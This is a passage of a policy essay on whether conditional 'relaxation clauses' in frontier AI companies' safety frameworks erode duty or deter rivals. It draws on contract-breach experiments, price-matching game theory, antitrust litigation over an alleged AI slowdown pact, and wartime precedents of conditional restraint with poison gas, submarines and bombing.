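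Other research suggests that a written exit does not excuse everything. Seiler (2017), in *Do Liquidated Damages Clauses Affect Strategic Mortgage Default Morality?*, asked 1,938 US homeowners to rate a couple who had stopped paying their mortgage from 1 (immoral) to 8 (moral). He varied whether the mortgage contained a damages clause and why the couple had stopped paying.

| Why the couple stopped paying | Average rating without the clause | Average rating with the clause |
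|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 3.76 | 4.07 |
| Illness and financial trouble | 5.61 | 5.87 |
| They could pay but no longer found it worthwhile | 3.39 | 3.40 |

The clause made a small difference when the homeowners did not know the reason (p = 0.043), and perhaps when the couple had been ill (p = 0.076). It made no difference when the couple could have paid (p = 0.926). The clause also stated that the lender would receive the same return either way, so readers may have been more lenient because they thought nobody would lose money. The effect of a written exit alone could therefore be even smaller.

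If employees judge their company in the same way, a relaxation clause would do little to excuse it for dropping a safeguard that was inconvenient but easy to keep. The clause would be a better excuse if the company seemed to have no choice.

Companies will often be able to present relaxing a safeguard as a way to avoid a loss. *Breach Is For Suckers* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, 2010) explains why people consider it worse to break a contract for a gain than to avoid a loss. In an older survey by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, 77% of people thought it unfair for a profitable company to cut wages by 5% because it could easily replace its workers, but only 32% objected if the company was losing money. A relaxation clause applies only after a rival has moved, so using it looks like avoiding a loss. A developer that dropped a safeguard to keep its lead could also say it was protecting its position.

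Most of these studies asked people to imagine a choice, but in Wilkinson-Ryan's *Demand for Breach*, participants played for real money. One player, the Receiver, promised to divide $12 equally with a partner who had given up a smaller sum to make the deal possible. The Receiver then learned that she could instead spend $10 of it on another task, which would pay her between $11 and $30 and leave her partner with $2 instead of $6. Of the participants, 18.6% would break the deal for any profit, 27.9% would not break it even for the highest payout, and the rest would break it only if the payout was high enough.

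This game had no exit clause, but it shows how many people a clause could influence. People who will break a promise for any gain do not need a clause, and it may not sway those who refuse the highest offer. The remaining half or so keep their promises until the gain is large enough, and a written exit could lead them to break a promise for a smaller gain.

Who chose the terms may also matter. *The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages* (Depoorter, Freund and Hoeppner, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which people kept their side of a contract less often when the parties had set the damages themselves, but not when the damages came from outside. Developers write their own clauses, so if this result applies to them, an exception that a regulator wrote into the rules for everyone might do less harm to motives than one a company granted itself.

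### When incentives do not crowd out duty

Crowding out is common but far from universal. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) reviewed fifty experiments and found that incentives often weakened people's moral and social motives and, less commonly, strengthened them. An earlier survey, *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000), also found convincing evidence of both effects.

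The effect of an incentive seems to depend partly on what people think it is for. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026), a meta-analysis of research on free software developers, describes the theory that rewards weaken motivation if people consider them controlling and strengthen it if they consider them supportive. It cites an earlier study of developers working on Apache, a widely used web server, whose motivation did not fall when they were paid. This may be the most relevant exception for AI companies, because the Apache developers were skilled engineers who cared about their work. Broad reviews cited in *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) also found that money can influence socially useful behaviour, depending on the design and the setting.

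Even fines for late parents can work. A French city introduced them after involving parents in a working group. It said the fines were for the trouble that lateness caused the staff, not for its cost. The amount depended on the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could eventually exclude a child. After a year, lateness had fallen, whereas in Haifa it had risen. Since the city did all of this at once, nobody can tell which part reduced lateness, but the parents had less reason to think they were buying extra time.

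Having a say can also strengthen a sense of duty. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, contrasts the Swiss waste site with Swiss referendums, which tend to raise civic virtue by letting citizens take part in decisions. If a developer involved its safety staff in writing a clause and justified it by the danger to the public, it might therefore avoid some of the damage that a clause drafted by lawyers would cause.

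### How far the contract evidence carries over

A relaxation clause involves no payment or fine, so the Haifa and Swiss results provide little direct evidence for or against it. The contract experiments are a closer comparison because they changed only the written terms, but they differ from AI safety in who agreed to the deal and who gets compensation.

In the contract experiments, the other party had agreed to the exit and would receive money if someone used it, which probably explains much of the moral relief. The people an AI model might harm have not agreed to such a clause, and a developer that relaxes its safeguards does not pay them for the added risk. Publishing the clause warns them but does not obtain their consent. A relaxation clause should therefore ease consciences less than a clause between a buyer and a seller.

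The contracts also let people leave at any time, while a relaxation clause applies only if a rival lacks comparable safeguards. The experiments are therefore most relevant to the moment when a developer may use its clause. The critics' argument depends on a stronger effect, in which people come to care less about safeguards even though the condition has not been met, and none of the contract experiments tested for it.

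Companies may be less open to crowding out than individuals because they have less of a moral motive to lose. Seligman argues that large commercial firms do not consider breach of contract wrong, and that they treat a contract as a choice between performing and paying damages, taking whichever is cheaper. If frontier developers have always treated their frameworks this way, a relaxation clause only states what their managers already thought.

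Wilkinson-Ryan doubts that norms matter so little in business. Some companies want to keep their promises, and others fear the reaction if they don't. She cites the argument that reverse break-up fees, which a buyer pays for abandoning a takeover, reduce the stigma of walking away. If businesspeople thought of every contract as an option, there would be no stigma to reduce. She also recalls interviews from the 1960s in which the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay found that Wisconsin businessmen saw nothing wrong in "cancelling an order". Their acceptance of the exit went with the name they used for it, and one lawyer's clients objected when he called these cancellations breaches of contract.

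### The people who would apply the clause

A clause is more likely to influence a company's behaviour through its staff. Engineers decide how thoroughly to test a filter, and managers decide whose objections to take seriously. Many of them see this as a professional responsibility, not just company policy, in keeping with the engineering codes that put public safety first.

Professional motives can be stronger than financial ones. Jonathan Kolstad's *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013) examines how heart surgeons responded when Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on their results. The report cards could affect a surgeon's income by attracting patients or driving them away, but they also gave surgeons new information about their own performance. Kolstad separated the two effects and found that surgeons responded four times as strongly to the new information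 as to the profit incentive.

The surgeons in Kolstad's study cared about good results for their own sake, even though they could lose patients to competitors. If safety engineers are similar, AI companies benefit from a great deal of care that they neither pay for nor enforce. An exit clause that weakened this motive could do serious damage, but a motive strong enough to persist under competition might also survive the clause.

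A stated exit may change which arguments count in a meeting more than it changes how engineers feel. Suppose a safety team wants three more weeks to fix a filter that should block questions about biological weapons. Under an unconditional policy, the discussion is about whether the filter works, which the safety team knows the most about. If the policy has a relaxation clause and a rival has just released a similar model, someone can ask whether the company still needs the filter at all. The discussion then turns to the rival's model and safeguards. People who follow the market may have more to say about those than the people who built the filter, so the safety team could lose the argument even if its engineers care as much as ever.

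Something similar happened the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Engineers at the contractor recommended postponing the launch. As Tenbrunsel recounts in the passage on The Dish, the contractor's managers were asked to make a "management decision" and chose to go ahead. She thinks this description made the lives at stake easier to overlook, although nobody had offered the engineers money to change their minds.

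Staff may also react badly when managers use an exit. Wilkinson-Ryan describes an experiment in which Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder had buyers offer sellers either a fixed price or a price range. Sellers who agreed to a low fixed price still delivered normal quality, but sellers were more likely to deliver poor quality when the buyer offered a range and then chose a low price within it. A safety team might likewise accept a modest standard that its company always keeps, yet resent a company that promises a high standard and later uses an exit clause to lower it. The team would be reacting to the company's use of the clause, so it might work as hard as before if it expected the clause to stay unused.

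Researchers could test the trade claim by giving AI engineers a version of Wilkinson-Ryan's questionnaire. Some engineers would read a safety framework with a relaxation clause, and others would read the same framework without it. All would then say how large a commercial gain would justify dropping a particular safeguard, in a scenario where a rival has released a dangerous model without protections and in one where it has not. If engineers who had read the clause accepted a smaller gain even in the second scenario, the clause would have weakened the duty itself. If they accepted a smaller gain only in the first, they would be applying the exception as written.

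### What employees said in July 2026

The best public evidence of what staff across the industry think about restraint is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. They warn that automated AI research could accelerate progress until no one can understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want to act together because, they write, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

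The signatories include decision-makers such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government got involved.

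In Bicchieri's terms, the statement is good evidence of a normative expectation, because employees can now see that many people at rival companies think the industry ought to be able to slow down. The signatories' empirical expectations are much more pessimistic, since they describe strong pressure on every company to keep going. On her account, people with both beliefs will not follow a norm of slowing down, even if they sincerely endorse it, because they do not expect enough others to follow it. This pattern fits conditional cooperators better than people who regard safety as a commodity.

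However, the statement does not cover relaxation clauses or whether a company may drop a safeguard because a rival has none. Slowing the development of new models is different from protecting existing ones, so an engineer could think it pointless for one company to slow down alone and still refuse to release a model without a working filter. Signing did not commit anyone to refusing such a release, either. Because the signatories chose to take part, we can't tell from their number how many colleagues disagreed or thought the statement too weak.

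Signers at the same company could also use the text's description of competitive pressure for different purposes. A safety researcher may have signed to remove the pressure that keeps her employer from doing the right thing. A manager who also signed could quote the text the following month to explain why the company cannot wait for her safety filter.

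## Whether openly stated conditions keep rivals in line

A clause that weakens its author's own sense of duty might still do some good if it kept rivals from relaxing first. Defenders of such clauses hope for deterrence and assurance, two effects that economists have studied in promises to match a competitor's price. These promises can keep prices high, even though they look like tough competition, because a company gains little from a price cut that its competitors match at once.

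### How a promise to match removes the gain from moving first

Salop (1982) explained how this happens in *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, a working paper that became a book chapter in 1986. His example has two companies, which he named Ethyl and DuPont after the makers of a petrol additive in a then-recent US antitrust case. Each charges a high or a low price. The table gives their profits for one period, with Ethyl's first.

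| | DuPont charges the high price | DuPont charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethyl charges the high price** | 100, 100 | −10, 140 |
| **Ethyl charges the low price** | 140, −10 | 70, 70 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. If both prices are high and Ethyl cuts its own, it earns 40 more per period until DuPont matches the cut, then 30 less per period than it did at the start. Whether the cut pays depends on how long DuPont takes to respond. Suppose each period is a month, Ethyl looks a year ahead, and prices stay low once both companies have cut them. The cut pays if DuPont takes six months, since Ethyl gains 240 and then loses 180, but not if DuPont takes five, since Ethyl then gains 200 and loses 210.

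Now suppose that both companies have promised their customers to match any lower offer, which Salop calls a meeting competition clause. In the strictest form of the clause, the seller can't refuse to match, so when Ethyl cuts its price, DuPont's customers get the lower price too. This rules out the two outcomes in which only one company charges the lower price. Ethyl now gets 100 if it keeps its price and 70 if it cuts it, so it keeps its price.

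The clause also helps companies raise prices. A company that raised its price alone would normally lose customers and earn −10 until its rival followed. With the clause, its customers keep paying the rival's lower price until the rival raises it, so the company loses nothing by going first. A relaxation clause might similarly make a developer more willing to adopt an expensive safeguard first, since it could retreat if nobody followed. This is probably the best version of the assurance claim for such clauses, although it concerns the developer's own confidence rather than its rival's.

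Salop also describes a weaker clause that lets the seller either match a competitor's lower offer or release the customer from the contract. It still discourages secret discounts, because a customer who wants to leave has to tell the seller about the offer. But a seller that would lose money by matching can decline. The strict version is more believable because the customer can sue a seller that refuses to match.

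OpenAI's clause is weaker than either of these. It allows OpenAI to adjust a safeguard but doesn't require it to, and no customer can insist that it does. Few people would want a court to force a company to remove a safeguard, but because the clause isn't binding, a rival has to judge from OpenAI's interests whether it would respond.

### Experiments on price guarantees

Laboratory markets mostly support Salop's reasoning. He cites an experiment in which David Grether and Charles Plott compared markets with and without practices from the Ethyl case: a guarantee that every buyer would get the seller's lowest price, public price lists, and advance notice of increases. Prices were higher with the practices. Because the experiment combined several practices, it does not show what a promise to match would do by itself.

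Dugar (2007) tested price-matching promises in *Price-Matching Guarantees and Equilibrium Selection in a Homogenous Product Market*. Participants playing sellers could offer to match the lowest price in the market. Most did, and prices rose towards the level a cartel would have chosen.

The effect is weaker if the guarantee is a hassle to use. A shopper who must bring proof of the lower price and argue with a manager may prefer to buy from the cheaper shop, in which case cutting the price wins customers again. In *Hassle Costs, Price-Matching Guarantees and Price Competition*, Dugar and Sorensen (2006) found that prices were lower when some buyers faced this kind of hassle.

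The four conditions in OpenAI's clause similarly protect the public from a hasty decision but give the rival that moved first more time to profit. The clause would deter rivals more if OpenAI could use it overnight, but it would be a much worse safety policy.

### Threats, promises and binding offers

Price guarantees work through a rule that both sides know will apply, whereas companies that only talk to each other have to rely on what they say. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, had pairs of participants play a pricing game, then a second game in which each could punish the other for cheating in the first. Cheating was profitable unless the players understood that punishment would follow. When they could write to each other freely beforehand, the most effective message was a credible threat to punish cheating. Promises to cooperate also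 helped, but less.

In another version of the experiment, participants could send only a limited set of messages. These included threats of punishment, but participants made no credible threats. Cooperation increased when Cooper and Kühn let players talk again after someone cheated. This went against some economic theory, by which players who can talk again might forgive the cheat, since punishment hurts them both, and this should make their threats less believable.

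These results favour explicit wording. "We will relax this safeguard if you do" resembles the messages that worked, whereas OpenAI's wording describes what the company may do without addressing anyone in particular. But the participants were trying to agree on prices in private with one partner. A safety framework has many readers, and a threat that works on competitors may also alarm regulators.

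Assurance works best when an offer binds the person who makes it. In the public-goods game described earlier, four players have 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player. A player who gives all 20 while the others give nothing ends up with 8, but if all four give everything, each ends up with 32. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings*, studied a rule under which each player makes a binding statement of the form "I will contribute if at least this many of us do", and the statements are then carried out together.

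A player who contributes only if at least three players do can't lose, because three contributions leave each contributor with 24, more than the 20 she started with. But if everyone sets that condition, one player can withdraw while the other three contribute, and end up with 44. If everyone requires all four to contribute, a player who withdraws stops the project and ends up with 20 instead of 32. The strictest condition therefore removes the gain from free-riding, but it also lets any one player block the project.

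In the experiments, people contributed more under this rule than when they simply decided whether to give. *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Repeated Public Goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extended the rule to contributions of different sizes.

Anthropic has made an offer of this kind. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes an essay by the Anthropic Institute, part of the company. The Institute expects that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The offer lacks the mechanism used in the laboratory, where a computer collected the statements and carried them out at the same moment, so nobody had to go first or check on the others. The Institute acknowledges in the essay that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who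 decides.

### What deterrence requires of a rival

A promise to match a rival's behavior restrains the rival only if whoever made the promise can see what the rival does and responds quickly, the rival expects that response, and the response hurts the rival. AI safeguards meet these conditions unevenly.

Developers can see one another's releases but little of one another's safeguards, and Felstead expects verification to be technically difficult even for companies that have agreed to a pause. Salop adds that a company may notice a breach and still tolerate it. In one of his examples, Ethyl has promised all its customers the same price. If DuPont offers discounts to only a few customers, Ethyl's profit falls from 100 to 80. Responding with a price cut for everyone would reduce Ethyl's profit to 60, so it does nothing. A developer might likewise tolerate a rival that lifted its safeguards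 for a handful of large clients.

A company can retaliate quickly by switching off a filter in an afternoon, but a return to mutual restraint will be slow because building a filter may take months.

Belief is the easiest condition to meet, which limits what a clause can add. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a developer gets 3 if both keep their safeguards, 4 if it relaxes alone and 1 if both relax. If it thinks its rival will match it immediately with probability *r*, its expected payoff from relaxing is 4 − 3*r*, which is less than 3 when *r* is above one third. A clause that raises *r* from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore deters this developer. But a developer that already put *r* at 0.8, because it assumed that everyone relaxes under pressure, would have been deterred without a clause.

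The last condition is the hardest to meet. When a company matches a rival's price cut, it takes sales away from that rival. But if a developer drops its filter against questions about biological weapons because a rival did, the rival may hardly notice, since few customers choose a model for that filter. The harm falls mainly on the people the filter protected. If the rival skipped safety tests to release sooner, a competitor that skips them later can't take away the months the rival gained.

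Those months can make it profitable to relax first. With the same payoffs per month and a one-year horizon, a developer that relaxes first gains 1 a month until its rival responds and loses 2 a month afterwards, so it gains overall only if the response takes more than eight months. If the head start also leaves it with an advantage worth 1.5 a month for the rest of the year, the threshold falls to four months. If the advantage is worth 2 or more, any delay makes relaxing profitable. Deterrence is therefore unreliable in a race where early leads last, which is also the kind of race developers give as their reason for having clauses.

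Conditional restraint is also harder to sustain among many companies than between two sellers in a laboratory. Suppose a developer has five competitors, and each has a 10% chance of relaxing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 41%. If one careless company is enough to trigger the clause, the four careful ones can't prevent this by behaving well, and they then face a more dangerous market.

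### When the author would like to relax

The argument so far assumes that the company that wrote the clause would rather have everyone keep their safeguards. This may not be true of some companies. Suppose a developer gets 2 if both companies keep their safeguards and 3 if both relax, because it thinks the safeguards are more of a burden than they are worth. It may have adopted them to satisfy its staff or the public. This developer would welcome a careless competitor, because it could then relax its own safeguards as it already wanted to and point to its policy, so the clause works as permission rather than as a threat.

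The clause might still deter a rival that doesn't want everyone to become less careful. But the accompanying promise to stay careful as long as others do means little from a company that is waiting for a reason to stop.

Outsiders can't observe a company's preferences directly, but they can look at how it prepares to use the clause. A company that hopes never to use it has good reason to warn the careless rival first, give it time to fix the problem, and say when the safeguard would be restored. OpenAI's clause requires it to acknowledge the adjustment publicly but doesn't require any of these steps. That does not prove that OpenAI wants to relax its safeguards, since a company may leave the steps out to stay flexible.

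Salop's analysis contains an alternative that avoids the problem. Ethyl and DuPont could each contract to pay an outside party 50 if it cut its price and the other did not. The company that cut its price would then earn 90 instead of 140, less than the 100 it started with, and nobody would have to retaliate. Developers could in principle do something similar by depositing money that they would forfeit if they relaxed first. The penalty would fall on the company responsible, whereas a relaxation clause punishes it by exposing the public to more danger.

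### When restraint looks like collusion

Salop described ways for companies to keep prices up without breaking the law against price-fixing, which is why antitrust authorities dislike them. Farrell (2023), in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects*, notes that similar mechanisms can harm customers in ways other than raising prices. The more effectively a conditional promise restrains competitors, the more it resembles a practice regulators already distrust.

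Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

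Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In the 1978 case over the engineers' ban on competitive bidding, the Supreme Court called the argument that competition would endanger the public "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient towards AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction.

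A company's legal risk depends on how firmly it commits itself. Felstead considers several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

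Commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection make a pause effective. As Felstead points out, a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed. The law therefore pushes developers towards policies that they write, interpret and enforce alone. These policies are the least likely to deter or reassure anyone.

A relaxation clause that a company writes alone should be fairly safe, since using it puts more products on the market. A commitment to delay a model if competitors do the same is riskier, because it reads like an offer that another company could accept. Salop observed that companies forbidden to negotiate may reach an understanding through newspaper interviews and trade association meetings. A published safety framework or an essay by a chief executive could serve the same purpose.

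### The suit against four AI companies

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction.

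The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on public statements. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the responses as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they do not claim the companies' safety concerns are fake.

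Amodei had written that the government should at least enable such talks by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law. Stan adds that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. If a company asks whether coordination is lawful, plaintiffs may therefore use the question as evidence against it.

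No court has tested these allegations. Four executives may each favour slowing down without having agreed to anything, and supporting an idea does not commit them to limiting a product. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, noted in early October that the court had not certified a class, which it would have to do before the plaintiffs could represent other subscribers. No ruling in the case seems to have been reported by early December.

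The suit concerns the pace of development, not the clauses in safety frameworks, but it could still affect those clauses. Felstead had warned in June that years of litigation, with triple damages and follow-on suits, might deter a company even if it expected to win. In an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he made the same point about the mere possibility of antitrust action. A company lawyer who has read the complaint will probably want the next framework to mention competitors less often or in vaguer terms.

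### A waiver, guidance or a law

The companies' request for protection has met with suspicion. President Trump rejected their calls for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

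Part of the disagreement is about how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei asked in his essay for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Talking about how to test for a dangerous capability restrains competition far less than agreeing when to release a product, so someone could support the first and oppose the second.

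For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but the most common answer was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition at all, given the Supreme Court's decision in the engineers' case.

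Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a public inquiry into new guidelines for collaboration between competitors. Felstead would like such guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pause by the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright. A letter or guideline would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing, though it might make their case harder to win.

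Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. The statute would also give each developer a better reason to expect restraint from its American competitors than those competitors' own policies could. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

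## Conditional restraint in arms control and climate policy

Governments made conditional promises of restraint long before AI companies existed, and wars have tested some of them. When states banned poison gas in 1925, many joined while openly reserving the right to retaliate in kind. The ban had serious failures, but it lasted, and governments eventually replaced it with one that has no such exception. This history is evidence against the claim that announcing a condition destroys a norm.

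### A ban that states owed to one another

On 17 June 1925 delegates in Geneva signed a protocol that prohibits the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that it works like a contract. The parties "agree to be bound as between themselves", so each owes its promise to the other members. A member that suffers a gas attack may therefore reply with gas. A member also owes no restraint to an enemy that has not joined or could not join, such as a colony or an insurgent group.

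Many governments made these conditions explicit. ProCon's *Geneva Protocol* (1925) lists each state's reservations. The Soviet Union in 1928 and Britain in 1930 both declared that the ban bound them only towards other parties to the protocol, and that it would stop binding them towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke it. The second condition is much like a relaxation clause. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a summary by a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, concludes that the reservations and the protocol's contractual form turned the ban into a promise not to use the banned weapons first.

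Conditions like these were normal at the time. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) argues that the existing law of war grew out of rules which applied only between states with matching commitments and which a state could suspend when its enemy broke them.

Some of the delegates' worries at the 1925 conference would be familiar to an AI company. The United States first proposed restricting the gas trade. According to Zanders, Brazil's Admiral de Souza e Silva objected that if one powerful nation stayed out of the agreement, the gas-producing countries that complied would be dangerously exposed. The delegates were thinking of Russia, which had not attended.

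The norm against gas was also weak before states attached reservations to the ban. In 1920 the League of Nations' military advisers concluded that gas was cruel, but no more so than some other weapons if armies used it only against soldiers.

### Ethiopia and China

Italy joined the Protocol in 1928 without a reservation, but from December 1935 its aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia, which had also joined and had no gas to retaliate with. At the League, Italy defended the attacks as reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities, although Ethiopia had used no gas and the Protocol made no exception for other offences. The League had imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but they excluded oil, and it lifted them in July 1936. Italy thus found an excuse for using gas even though it had attached no conditions when it joined.

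Japan signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970, so it was not a party when it used gas in China. A Chinese message in U.S. State Department files reports that Japan used mustard gas at Ichang in October 1941, with cases certified by Chinese and foreign doctors, and made further attacks in eastern Chekiang. China asked other countries to denounce the attacks because it feared Japan would otherwise use gas on a larger scale.

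President Franklin Roosevelt threatened Japan with "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it kept using poison gas against China or any other ally (*Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*). Chinese reports of gas attacks continued, but the United States did not retaliate. It may have doubted the reports or, more likely, did not want to start a gas war on another country's behalf.

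Japan did not use gas against American forces on any comparable scale. The U.S. State Department's *Assurance by the Japanese Government that it would not use poison gas* (1944) describes Japan's offer to refrain from using gas provided the United States did too. The Vatican's representative in Washington wrote to the Secretary of State about the offer in February 1944. The stated condition seems to have had some effect between two armies that could both use gas, but much less for the Chinese soldiers it was supposed to protect.

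### The alibi that nobody used

In Europe, the main belligerents of the Second World War had all prepared for gas warfare, and most of their generals remembered the First World War, when gas killed about 90,000 soldiers. None of them used gas on a large scale against another belligerent.

Their leaders kept repeating the condition. *Poison gas* (1943) quotes a May 1942 broadcast in which Winston Churchill said that Britain would not use gas unless the enemy did so first, but that it had prepared "on a formidable scale". Roosevelt made a similar pledge on 8 June 1943. According to *Pressing at the Limits*, he promised that the United States would never use such weapons first, and said it would treat a gas attack on any ally as an attack on itself. He meant the enemy to hear this, and *Gas Warfare*, a newspaper report of the time, quotes his wish to make the position clear "beyond all doubt".

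The United States had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975, so Roosevelt's pledge was voluntary. He could have withdrawn it, as a company can withdraw a safety framework.

Berlin radio answered him the next day. According to the Grey River Argus' *No Gas Warfare* (1943), it accused the "Anglo-Saxons" of always "creating an alibi for using weapons" that international agreements forbid. Critics likewise claim that relaxation clauses provide an excuse, but in this case the prediction was wrong. The Allies did not use the alibi in the remaining two years of the war, though they had chances to. *Poison gas* mentions recurring charges that Germany had used gas against Russian forces and Yugoslav insurgents. In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas, and the gas killed more than 80 people. A government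 looking for a pretext could have blamed the Germans for the gas, but the Allies tried to keep the episode quiet.

It is harder to say whether the pledges kept Germany from using gas. Germany had tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything in the Allied stocks, but its experts wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. Fear of retaliation may well have restrained him, but that fear depended on what he thought the Allies had, and he could have expected them to retaliate even without Roosevelt's pledge.

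The published condition also did not always match the real one. In 1940, when Britain expected a German invasion, its commanders planned to use gas on troops landing on the beaches even if Germany had not used it first, which Britain's reservation did not allow. A rival relying on the reservation would have overestimated British restraint during an invasion, the situation that mattered most to Britain.

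### Submarines and bombing

Two other rules of the same period contrast with the gas ban. The first, the London Protocol of 1936, prohibited submarines from sinking a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats on the open sea did not generally count as safe. The rule contained no exception for an enemy that had broken it. Britain, the United States, Japan and Germany accepted it.

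Restraint in submarine warfare collapsed almost at once. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. The captain had disobeyed orders, but Germany loosened those orders step by step over the following months, and in August 1940 it announced that its submarines would sink ships without warning in a large area around Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

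The rule was hard for submarines to follow. They relied on surprise, had little room for survivors and were easy to sink on the surface. Britain had armed many of its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, so a submarine captain who surfaced to give a warning risked his own crew. Safety tests that delay a profitable model probably resemble this rule more than the gas ban, because the developer gives up something it badly wants.

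Although the London Protocol had no exit clause, the other side's conduct became an excuse after the war. The Nuremberg judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol. But they did not base his sentence on those breaches, because Britain had ordered its forces to sink ships on sight in one area and the United States had done the same across the Pacific.

The bombing of cities is a less encouraging precedent. When war began, Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany each agreed on the condition that their opponents did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month, but Britain and Germany mostly spared each other's cities until 1940. In May, the day after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, Britain approved raids on German industry. On 24 August German aircraft bombed central London, probably by mistake. Britain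 raided Berlin the next night, and in September Germany began its sustained bombing of London.

| Weapon | What states had promised | What happened between the main opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Not to use it first, with many reserving a right to reply | No large-scale use in Europe |
| Submarines | To protect crews, with no exception for an enemy's breach | Collapsed within a year |
| Bombing | To spare civilians if the enemy did | Collapsed within a year |

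The only rule that survived was conditional, and so was one of the rules that failed. Even if wording made no difference and each rule had an even chance of lasting, there would be a one-in-four chance that exactly one rule survived and that it was conditional. The comparison does show that stating a condition does not always ruin a norm and that leaving it out does not always save one.

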